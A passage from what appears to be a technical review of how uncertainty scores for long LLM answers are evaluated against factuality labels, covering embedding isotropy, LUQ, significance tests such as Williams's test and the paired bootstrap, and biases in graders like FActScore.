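Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, proposed a score that never splits the answers. An embedding model turns each of $N$ sampled answers into a vector, and the method scales every vector to length one. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how similar the answers are. These cosines form a matrix $K$ with ones on its diagonal. As in kernel language entropy, the score is a von Neumann entropy. Here it uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/N$ and is divided by its maximum:

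$$I = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The score is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. The name "isotropy" refers to the second case, in which the answers have no preferred direction. If the similarities in the Zeus example were cosines, the eigenvalues would be 0.704, 0.246, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score would be 0.56.

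Unlike kernel language entropy, the method needs no NLI model, heat kernel or choice of $t$. For 20 answers of about 500 words, the calculation took 1.8 seconds, compared with 302 seconds for LUQ-Atomic.

The study used biographies of 182 people, with ten answers of about 500 words per person, and averaged the factuality labels over the answers. It reports explained variance, $R^2$, for a straight line that predicts factuality from one score. The square root of $R^2$ is the Pearson coefficient without its sign, so a score that ranked answers the wrong way round would look just as good. The table gives $R^2$ for FActScore labels, with its square root in brackets.

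| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi 3.5 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropy, best of 13 embedding models | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.67 (0.82) | 0.61 (0.78) |
| Isotropy, worst of 13 embedding models | 0.65 (0.81) | 0.51 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.61) |
| LUQ-Atomic | 0.66 (0.81) | 0.37 (0.61) | 0.19 (0.44) |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.34 (0.59) | 0.03 (0.17) | 0.02 (0.14) |
| Degree score | 0.28 (0.53) | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.03 (0.16) |
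| Semantic entropy | 0.14 (0.37) | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.12) |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.09 (0.30) | 0.03 (0.17) | 0.03 (0.16) |

For Llama, isotropy correlates with factuality only slightly better than LUQ-Atomic does, and the two are tied when isotropy uses the worst embedding model. For the other two models, isotropy is clearly better with every embedding model. The eigenvalue sum has a correlation of 0.59 for Llama but almost zero for GPT-4.1 Mini.

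The SelfCheckGPT result is hard to reconcile with earlier work. The method's coefficient for Llama is 0.30, against 0.81 for LUQ-Atomic, though the two make similar calculations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SelfCheckGPT was never more than 0.11 behind LUQ-Atomic. Scoring individual claims may help more in longer answers, but such a large gap could also come from how Bhardwaj and colleagues implemented SelfCheckGPT.

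The "best of 13" row is also optimistic, because a different embedding model came first for each of the three language models and a user without labels couldn't know which to choose. On a separate set of topics from the quiz collection TriviaQA, with labels from the paper's own grading method, isotropy explained between 0% and 27% of the variance for Llama. Perplexity, a simple measure based on token probabilities, explained 9%, which was more than isotropy did with five of the 13 embedding models. The paper's claim that isotropy outperforms existing methods "across the board" is therefore too strong.

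The entropy itself seems to contribute little. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried the Frobenius norm of $K$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for a fixed number of answers depends only on the average squared cosine between pairs. In a test on Phi's answers to the TriviaQA prompts, the norm's explained variance was never more than 0.02 below the entropy's. Most of the method's success thus comes from measuring similarity with embeddings, and averaging the squared cosines would work nearly as well as computing the entropy.

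### Knowledge graphs and a reversed sign

Yuan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *KG-UQ*, also used embeddings but first reduced each answer to a knowledge graph, a list of triples such as "Haagensen, born in, Copenhagen". Their method joins an answer's triples into a simplified paragraph, embeds it and averages the distances between answers. For comparison, they also embedded the original answers directly.

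Embedding the answers directly gave a stronger Pearson correlation with factuality than using the graph for five of six models, including GPT-4o (−0.66 against −0.46) and Vicuna-33B (−0.84 against −0.77). The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where the graph strengthened the correlation from −0.24 to −0.55. Yuan and colleagues say the graph usually did worse because the language model extracting the triples may pick out different facts, or word the same fact differently, each time. This adds variation unrelated to the original model's uncertainty.

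LUQ's coefficients in this study are positive for four of the six models, when they should be negative. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of poor performance, but a method that had stopped working would give coefficients near zero. They report +0.68 for GPT-3.5 and +0.62 for Vicuna-33B, close in size to the −0.71 and −0.72 that Zhang and colleagues found. A reversal of this size looks more like a confidence score recorded as an uncertainty score, although the coefficients for both Llama models are negative, as expected. Until someone checks the code, we can't use these results as evidence for or against LUQ.

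### The studies side by side

The next table gives the four studies' designs and their Pearson coefficients on biographies. In every case, a positive coefficient means that less disagreement went with higher factuality. For Bhardwaj and colleagues, this direction is an assumption, because explained variance has no sign.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
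| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average words per answer | 206 to 307 | 80 to 96 | about 500 | not stated |
| Answers behind each label | first only | original only | all, averaged | all, averaged |
| LUQ, sentences | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.52 | – | −0.68 to 0.65 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 0.64 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.81 | – |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.30 to 0.73 | – | 0.14 to 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.68 |
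| BERTScore | 0.38 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.67 | – | – |
| Embeddings of whole answers | – | 0.37 to 0.56 | 0.61 to 0.87 | 0.24 to 0.84 |

The rows don't show how much better a method did in one study than in another. Even methods with the same name can be calculated differently. For example, Bouchard and colleagues apply the LUQ formulas only to the original answer and use a different NLI model.

Averaging factuality labels over several answers can noticeably strengthen a correlation without any improvement in the score, because it reduces noise in the labels. Suppose factuality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each answer deviates randomly from its prompt's level with a standard deviation of 0.10, independently of the score. A score with a coefficient of −0.80 for labels from one answer would then reach −0.88 for labels averaged over ten. This may partly explain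 why embeddings look so much stronger in the two studies that average their labels.

Fan and colleagues report claim-level correlations for closeness centrality on 50 prompts per dataset. Each data point is one claim labeled right or wrong, so their coefficients measure something different from those in this table and don't belong in it.

Some findings recur across the studies despite their differences. Using claims gave better results than using sentences in both studies that compared them, although the labels in one study may exaggerate the difference. Scores that apply an NLI model to pairs of whole biographies usually correlated weakly with factuality and were especially unreliable for the stronger GPT models. On biographies, simple similarity between whole answers was competitive with other methods whenever it was measured with BERTScore or a good embedding model.

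A few samples also seem to be enough. Going from one extra sample to three raised the AUROC of Bouchard and colleagues' claim-response scores by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that six to eight answers did about as well as ten.

The LUQ variants ranked differently in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ-Pair beat LUQ for all six models. In the later study, the matched-sentence version of the same formula did worse than the sentence-response version for all five models, by 0.08 to 0.23. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the classifier, the answer length or some other part of the set-up.

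The strongest claim-based and embedding-based methods can be compared only indirectly, through LUQ-Atomic. Plain claim-response entailment beat the LUQ-Atomic formula by 0.02 to 0.18 in one study, and isotropy with the best embedding model beat LUQ-Atomic by 0.06 to 0.34 in another. This doesn't establish that isotropy is the better method, because the two studies used different models, answer lengths and labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues left out the claim graph because a typical prompt produced over 600 distinct claims, which would have required about 6,000 model calls. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that long-answer methods that score only the whole response, a group that includes isotropy, might outperform the ones they tested.

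## When is a difference between two coefficients real?

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of those that researchers could have used, and a different sample would give somewhat different coefficients. A confidence interval estimates how different. For the Pearson coefficient, the usual interval relies on a transformation introduced by the statistician R. A. Fisher:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

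For a sample of $n$ prompts, $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, whatever the true correlation is. The 95% interval for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, and reversing the transformation at both ends gives the interval for the correlation.

For example, a coefficient of 0.50 has a $z$ of 0.549. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.045, so the interval runs from 0.461 to 0.637 for $z$ and from 0.43 to 0.56 for the coefficient. The table gives more cases.

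| Coefficient | 50 prompts | 183 prompts | 500 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.16 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

With 50 prompts, a coefficient of 0.50 is compatible with anything from a weak to a fairly strong relationship. The formula assumes that the scores and labels are jointly normal, so these intervals are approximate. Intervals for Spearman coefficients are usually slightly wider.

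### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Checking whether two methods' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. On GPT-4's biographies, Zhang and colleagues report coefficients of −0.604 for LUQ and −0.531 for SelfCheckGPT. If these come from the 433 of 500 people GPT-4 agreed to write about, the intervals are −0.66 to −0.54 and −0.60 to −0.46. They overlap, but that doesn't mean the difference could easily be chance.

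Both methods scored the same biographies, so if the sample happens to contain many people for whom disagreement predicts errors well, both coefficients will be stronger than usual, and the gap between them may hardly change. In *cocor*, a paper on software for comparing correlations, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) state that a valid comparison must test the two correlations directly against each other, and that many popular statistics packages lack such a test.

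Williams's test is a common choice. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two methods' correlations with factuality, $\bar r$ for their average and $r_{AB}$ for the correlation between the two methods' scores. The test statistic is

$$t = (r_A - r_B)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,|R| + \bar r^2 (1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$|R| = 1 - r_A^2 - r_B^2 - r_{AB}^2 + 2\,r_A r_B r_{AB}$$

With several hundred prompts, a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. (Steiger's test, from 1980, uses the same three correlations.)

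Papers rarely report $r_{AB}$, and Zhang and colleagues don't, so the next table uses three assumed values. It compares LUQ with SelfCheckGPT for GPT-4 and for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where the coefficients were −0.851 and −0.845 on about 495 biographies. The signs don't affect the result, so the table gives the absolute value of $t$.

| Correlation between the two scores | GPT-4, gap of 0.073 | Gemini, gap of 0.006 |
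| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

LUQ's lead for GPT-4 is significant in all three rows, even though the separate intervals overlap. The last row is probably the most realistic, since LUQ and SelfCheckGPT make nearly the same calculation. The lead for Gemini is not significant in any row.

The number of prompts needed also depends on how strongly the two methods' scores correlate with each other. For coefficients of 0.70 and 0.66, for example, the difference becomes significant with about 240 prompts if the scores correlate at 0.9, but only with about 1,000 if they correlate at 0.5. With the same number of prompts, a small lead over a similar method can therefore be better established than the same lead over a very different one.

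### The paired bootstrap

Williams's test applies to Pearson coefficients and assumes normality. The paired bootstrap needs neither restriction, and it works for Spearman coefficients and AUROCs too. It has five steps:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing the factuality label and both methods' scores.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
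3. Compute both methods' coefficients from the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% interval for the difference.

If the interval excludes zero, the sample is large enough to say which method correlates better on prompts of this kind.

The six invented prompts from the Pearson example show why both methods need to use the same draw of prompts. The score in that example had a coefficient of −0.91. If a second method gives prompts A to F the scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, its coefficient is −0.74 and the gap is 0.17. If the first draw is A, A, C, D, F and F, the coefficients become −0.97 and −0.81. Both coefficients move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap only changes to 0.16. With separate draws, they would have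 moved independently, which would have added noise to the gap.

Agnimo and colleagues follow this approach for AUROCs. They use 1,000 resamples and give both methods in a comparison the same ones.

Their study covers 46 uncertainty methods, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Even if all 46 were equally good, any such test would find about 50 pairs significantly different at the 5% level. When a paper tests many methods and variants, some of the significant differences are likely to be due to chance, and the best method's coefficient will tend to be slightly inflated.

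### Tiny p-values against zero

Many papers report a p-value beside each coefficient. This is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the true correlation were zero. It will be very small for any reasonable method tested on a few hundred prompts, and it doesn't test whether one method beats another.

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, for example, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models write 12 programs for each of several hundred programming problems and grouped the programs by their outputs. They then compared ordinary semantic entropy with a version that takes half of the programs from a second model. For Qwen3-14B, the correlation with correctness was −0.6852 for the ordinary version (p ≈ $10^{-75}$) and −0.7037 for the discrete form of the two-model version (p ≈ $2 \times 10^{-77}$). These p-values show that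 both correlations differ from zero, but the table has no test of whether the gap of about 0.02 between them is real.

For gpt-oss-120B, the two versions have almost the same coefficient (−0.6751 and −0.6736) but very different p-values ($10^{-67}$ and $2 \times 10^{-43}$). A p-value depends only on the coefficient and the number of problems, so they imply about 500 problems for one version and 320 for the other. Unless there is a misprint, the two coefficients come from different sets of problems.

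The labels probably also differ, because each problem's label is the average correctness of its sampled programs, and half of the programs in the two-model version come from the second model. Williams's test assumes a single set of labels, so it wouldn't apply here. A bootstrap over the problems that both versions cover would still work, as long as each version keeps its own labels.

Another common but unreliable shortcut is to test each method's coefficient against zero and prefer the method that passes. With 50 prompts, a coefficient of 0.30 is significantly different from zero and one of 0.26 is not, but a gap of 0.04 in so small a sample is very weak evidence that the first method is better. MRC CBU's guide *Comparing pairs of correlations* refers readers to a 2017 paper by Shrout and Yip-Bannicq, which calls inferences from such patterns "questionable".

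### Thousands of claims from 50 prompts

Fisher's formula assumes that the data points are independent, but claims from the same answer are not. In studies that score individual claims, a few dozen biographies can yield thousands of data points, so the formula gives very narrow intervals that can be misleading.

The biography that wrongly called Rory Byrne an architect, for example, contained 11 claims, all false. Counting them as 11 independent errors would greatly overstate the evidence. Other answers about Byrne shared the mistake, so claims aren't independent across the answers to a prompt either.

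Fan and colleagues tested their question-asking method, IUQ, on 50 prompts from each of two datasets, with five answers per prompt. For GPT-4o's biographies, they report a correlation of 0.378 between IUQ's confidence scores and the right-or-wrong labels, with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.402. Fisher's formula gives exactly this interval if GPT-4o's 4,759 claims are treated as independent data points, but those claims came from 235 answers about 50 people.

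A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much wider the interval should be. If $N$ claims come from groups of about $m$ claims each, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

independent claims. Here $\kappa$ measures how similar claims from the same prompt are in what they contribute to the correlation, from 0 for unrelated claims to 1 for identical ones. There are about 95 claims per prompt.

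| Similarity $\kappa$ | Effective number of claims | 95% interval for IUQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,759 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| 0.1 | about 460 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.11 to 0.59 |

Even a similarity of 0.1 makes the interval three times as wide. The true value of $\kappa$ is unknown, but the Byrne example suggests that it isn't close to zero.

To avoid having to guess, the bootstrap can resample prompts instead of single claims. It draws 50 prompts with replacement and, each time it draws a prompt, takes all the claims from all five answers to that prompt. The rest of the procedure is the same, including identical draws for the methods being compared. With only 50 prompts, the interval may still be slightly too narrow, but it will be much closer to the right width than one based on 4,759 separate claims.

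Fan and colleagues present their intervals as evidence that the results are significant despite the small number of prompts. But the intervals and p-values concern each method's correlation with correctness, not the paper's main claim that IUQ beats earlier methods. On GPT-4o's biographies, IUQ has no visible advantage over closeness centrality, which has a coefficient of 0.377. On Mistral's, the two methods' coefficients are 0.703 and 0.543, a gap that may well remain after resampling by prompt.

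IUQ has the higher coefficient in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is some evidence that the difference is real, but weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would give, because all six models wrote about the same 50 people and the same 50 LongFact topics. An unusual selection of people could favor IUQ for every model at once.

The same caution applies to the paper's comparison of IUQ with a variant that looks for contradictions with later claims instead of earlier ones. IUQ has the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.008 to 0.035, and the variant leads by 0.002 in the other. Fan and colleagues conclude that the direction is essential, but with 50 prompts per dataset and no paired interval, it would be safer to call it "probably helpful".

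### Fixed ratios in the AGSC results

All of these tests take for granted that the published coefficients are separate measurements. One table of results raises doubts about that.

Luo and colleagues compared AGSC, which splits some neutral sentences and skips others, with 11 other methods, using biographies and LongFact prompts and three models. The table below gives the absolute values of the coefficients, which are all negative, for most of the methods.

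| Prompts and model | Coefficient | AGSC | LUQ | SAR | Kernel entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy | Degree score | Eccentricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | Pearson | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.438 | – | 0.329 | 0.219 |
| | Spearman | 0.665 | 0.529 | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.423 | – | 0.317 | 0.211 |
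| Biographies, Qwen2.5-32B | Pearson | 0.645 | 0.328 | 0.405 | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.262 | 0.246 | 0.197 | 0.131 |
| | Spearman | 0.646 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.382 | 0.339 | 0.318 | 0.254 | 0.169 |
| Biographies, Llama3-70B | Pearson | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.193 | 0.129 |
| | Spearman | 0.335 | 0.334 | 0.290 | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.134 |
| LongFact, GPT-4.1-mini | Pearson | 0.370 | 0.204 | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.184 | 0.163 | – | 0.122 | 0.082 |
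| | Spearman | 0.461 | 0.209 | 0.280 | 0.195 | 0.188 | 0.167 | – | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| LongFact, Qwen2.5-32B | Pearson | 0.291 | 0.175 | 0.210 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| | Spearman | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| LongFact, Llama3-70B | Pearson | 0.175 | 0.042 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| | Spearman | 0.229 | 0.089 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.036 |

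Three columns are fixed multiples of the LUQ column. Lexical similarity is 0.8 times LUQ, the degree score is 0.6 times LUQ, and eccentricity is 0.4 times LUQ. In the first row, for example, LUQ is 0.548 and the other three are 0.438, 0.329 and 0.219. These ratios hold in all 12 rows. Of the 36 values, 32 match to the last digit and the other four are off by 0.001, which the rounding of LUQ's own value can explain.

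SelfCheckGPT's coefficient is 0.9 times LUQ's in 11 rows. The exception is its Spearman coefficient for GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, which is 0.486 instead of 0.476. Semantic entropy's coefficient is 0.75 times LUQ's in all eight rows where it has a value.

The next table sets these ratios beside those from Zhang and colleagues' Pearson coefficients for biographies, which cover six models (three for semantic entropy).

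| Method | Ratio to LUQ, Luo and colleagues | Ratio to LUQ, Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.90 in 11 of 12 rows | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.80 in every row | 0.53 to 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 in every row with a value | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Degree score | 0.60 in every row | 0.06 to 0.81 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 in every row | 0.03 to 0.59 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.91 to 0.95 | – |
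| SAR | 0.87 to 2.26 | – |

Sampling error alone would prevent separately measured correlations from keeping fixed ratios like this. Suppose two methods have true correlations of 0.55 and 0.44 with factuality, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.8 with each other. With 500 prompts, the gap between the measured coefficients would typically vary by about 0.02 from one sample to another, which is about 20 times the table's smallest increment of 0.001.

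The ratios also stay the same between Pearson and Spearman, although the two coefficients respond differently to outliers and curved relationships. For Llama3-70B on LongFact, LUQ's coefficient rises from 0.042 with Pearson to 0.089 with Spearman, and the other five columns rise in the same proportion.

The arithmetic doesn't show how this happened. The paper mentions supplementary code, but its page in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's archive, lists only a PDF and a checklist. The authors don't appear to have explained the ratios in any public correction or reply.

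Until there is an explanation, these columns can't be used to rank the methods. Lexical similarity appears to beat the degree score for every model and dataset, but if one column is always three quarters of the other, the 12 rows aren't 12 separate pieces of evidence. The LUQ column is also uncertain, because a fixed ratio doesn't show which of the columns, if any, was measured. SAR has no fixed ratio, but its values for GPT-4.1-mini are unexplained because the method needs token probabilities.

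The columns for AGSC, LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic vary irregularly, as measured correlations normally do. AGSC has the strongest coefficient in 11 of the 12 rows. In the other row, LUQ-Pair reaches −0.178 and AGSC −0.175. Some of AGSC's leads are large, such as −0.708 against −0.572 for LUQ-Atomic on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, but others are tiny. On Llama3-70B's biographies, its Spearman coefficient is only 0.001 stronger than LUQ's, and even with 500 prompts the interval around either coefficient would extend about 0.08 in each direction.

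Publishing a file with each prompt's label and every method's score would resolve most of these questions. Readers could then recompute the coefficients, check whether the ratios persist, and run a paired bootstrap on the gaps. For a few hundred prompts and a dozen methods, the file would contain only several thousand numbers.

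## How does the choice of factuality label change the result?

A paired bootstrap shows how much a gap between two methods depends on the choice of prompts, but it reuses the same factuality labels, so labeling errors carry over into the resamples. Some of these errors weaken all the correlations alike, while others favor particular methods, and adding prompts doesn't remove that bias.

### Random errors

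Suppose each label equals the answer's true factuality plus an error unrelated to both the true factuality and the uncertainty score. The measured correlation is then the true correlation multiplied by $q$, the correlation between the labels and true factuality. Zhang and colleagues found a Pearson coefficient of 0.88 between FActScore's labels and human judgments. If the human judgments were exactly right, a score with a true coefficient of −0.80 would have a measured coefficient of about −0.70 in the benchmark.

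Every method's coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so with enough prompts the ranking stays the same. But the gaps between methods also shrink, which makes them harder to detect.

The figure of 0.88 is rough because it comes from 50 biographies, all by Yi-34B-Chat. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.93, so a true correlation of −0.80 could appear as anything from −0.64 to −0.74.

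Wrong verdicts on single claims matter less in long answers, because some of the errors cancel. Suppose each biography has 40 claims and true factuality varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, $q$ is still 0.96. If it gets 30% wrong, $q$ falls to 0.74.

With right-or-wrong labels, random errors pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip with probability $p$:

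$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p)\,A + p$$

According to a formula from Santilli and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels reduces an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 if right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of the answers are right, the same flips reduce it to 0.65, because half of the answers labeled wrong are then actually right.

### Errors that depend on the score

Label errors distort the comparison more when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias and prove that it can change the ranking of methods.

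Their argument starts from a pair of answers, one labeled right and one labeled wrong. If both labels are correct, the score orders the pair as the labels do with probability $A$, the true AUROC. If both are incorrect, the probability is $1 - A$. If only one is incorrect, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the probability is one half. When the label errors are unrelated to the score, the frequency of each case depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every method. A method with a higher true AUROC then also has a higher measured AUROC, if the labels are better than chance.

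This argument fails under mutual bias because the three probabilities no longer hold. If a method gives low uncertainty to answers wrongly labeled as correct, its measured AUROC will be too high.

For example, consider a test set with 50 short and 50 long answers, where half of each group is correct. A score that treats long answers as more uncertain has an AUROC of 0.50, counting ties as half. If the labels mark 10 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong and make no other mistakes, that score's AUROC rises to 0.60. The AUROC of a method whose scores don't depend on length falls from 0.80 to 0.75, because the labeling mistakes are unrelated to its scores.

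The Pearson coefficient behaves in a similar way. If the label errors are unrelated to true factuality but have a correlation of $r_{\text{error}}$ with the uncertainty score, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = q\,r_{\text{true}} + \sqrt{1 - q^2}\;r_{\text{error}}$$

With $q = 0.88$ and a true coefficient of −0.80, the measured coefficient is −0.70 if $r_{\text{error}}$ is zero, −0.85 if it is −0.3, and −0.56 if it is 0.3. The measured coefficients of two equally good methods could therefore differ by 0.29, however many prompts the benchmark has.

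The human check by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence about biographies. All seven methods in the check had stronger Pearson correlations with FActScore than with the human labels. LUQ's coefficient, for example, was −0.73 with FActScore and −0.69 with the human labels. If FActScore's labels were human judgments plus random error, every method's correlation with FActScore would be the weaker of the two, and LUQ's would be −0.61.

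Mutual bias could explain this, but so could noise in the human labels, since the annotators graded whole sentences on a coarse scale from 1 to 3. Random errors in both sets of labels would fit LUQ's figures if the correlation with true factuality were 0.96 for FActScore and 0.91 for the annotators' grades. Fifty biographies are too few to decide between these explanations, or to say whether LUQ or SelfCheckGPT is better under human labels. LUQ's Spearman coefficient is stronger than SelfCheckGPT's with FActScore (−0.71 against −0.67) but slightly weaker with the human labels (−0.68 against −0.69).

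### How answer length misled short-answer benchmarks

Santilli and colleagues then tested whether mutual bias affects real comparisons. They kept eight uncertainty methods fixed and changed only the rule for deciding whether an answer was right. The study covered seven such rules, four sets of questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters each.

The models had to answer in one complete sentence, while reference answers in such datasets are often a word or two long. ROUGE-L penalizes this difference in length. If the reference is "Olympia", the correct full-sentence answer from the Zeus example counts as wrong at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

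Uncertainty scores that multiply token probabilities also penalize long answers. When the label and the score both penalize length, their agreement makes the score look as if it can detect errors.

When the factuality labels came from word overlap or embeddings, counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the uncertainty methods. When the labels came from model judges, which are language models that compare the answer with the reference, the same counts came last. The ranking of the uncertainty methods also changed, most of all for sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on the model's internal states.

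To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people rate each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The labels that agreed best with the raters came from a prompted model with 72 billion parameters and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall came next. It measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score. This is also a weakness, since an answer that listed every Greek city would get full marks whenever the reference was one of them. The rankings of uncertainty methods were more stable across these three labels than across the others.

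The raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so any mistakes in the reference answers carry over into their ratings.

All the methods in this experiment needed token probabilities or internal states. LUQ and discrete semantic entropy don't multiply token probabilities, so length may distort black-box comparisons less. But the proof applies to anything that influences both the uncertainty score and the factuality label. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another possible influence, because they could raise an uncertainty score and reduce the overlap with the reference.

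### Picking a favorable label

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing the label after the fact. For each method, they searched for the labeling rule that made it look best and counted how often the method ranked in the top three under that rule. They compared this with its count under an average of several model judges. The table gives some of their results.

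| Method | In top three, average of judges | In top three, most favorable label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| SAR | 13% | 19% |

A paper that reports results under only one labeling rule therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if the rule or its cut-off is unusual.

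The table also shows that, even under the model judges, answer length reached the top three more often than semantic entropy or SAR, whereas it came last in the study by Santilli and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and Ielanskyi and colleagues included some without instruction tuning. Some models' longer answers may also be wrong more often, so good performance by a length count doesn't prove that the labels are biased.

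Model judges also add some noise, because their verdicts vary with the prompt, the choice of judge and random sampling. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

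If two methods are evaluated against the same labels, some of the label noise affects both and cancels out of the difference between their results. Averaging the judges' labels doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges make.

### Checking against a single page

For long answers, the grader's verdict depends on the source text it receives. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70% of the claims.

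The main reason was that it relied on a single Wikipedia page. The page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so that claim counts as unsupported in Flaherty's biography, even though the film's own page confirms it.

If FActScore marked the same share of true claims as unsupported in every biography and made no other mistakes, all the labels would shrink in proportion and both correlation coefficients would stay the same. These errors can distort the correlation when that share varies between biographies. Obscure people probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, which leave more true claims without support, and models also disagree more about obscure people. This would favor every method that measures disagreement. Comparing the share of missed claims with the length of each page would show whether the effect is large.

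Zhao and colleagues' own grader, BAFE, checks the Wikipedia page first and runs a web search only for the claims that fail. It agreed with the human majority on 89% of the claims and cost about $0.07 per answer, compared with $0.02 for FActScore. Labeling 500 biographies would cost roughly $35 with BAFE instead of $10 with FActScore, which is a small increase for much more accurate labels.

Longer answers also really were less accurate when scored with BAFE. When GPT-4o was asked for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. The experiments suggest that the model runs out of the facts it recalls most reliably and moves on to less certain ones. A score that merely rose with length could therefore correlate with factuality even if every label were correct, although the drop in accuracy in this experiment was small.

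### Accuracy or quantity

Even if every claim is judged correctly, the verdicts still have to be combined into one score. *FactAlign* (2024) describes two ways to do this. FActScore uses the share of claims that are supported, which ignores omissions. An F1 score rewards both accuracy and the amount of correct information.

For an answer with $m$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, Agnimo and colleagues compute

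$$F_K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{s}{K},\, 1\right)$$

Here $P$ is the share of the answer's $m$ claims that are supported, and $R$ compares the number of supported claims, $s$, with a quota $K$, set to 32. When $s \le K$, the formula simplifies to $2s/(m + K)$.

The choice can reverse the order of two answers. The table uses invented ones.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Supported share | F1 with $K = 32$ | F1 with $K = 10$ |
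| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Long | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

If the method gives the short answer the lower uncertainty score, it orders the pair correctly according to the supported share and F1 with a quota of 10, but incorrectly according to F1 with a quota of 32.

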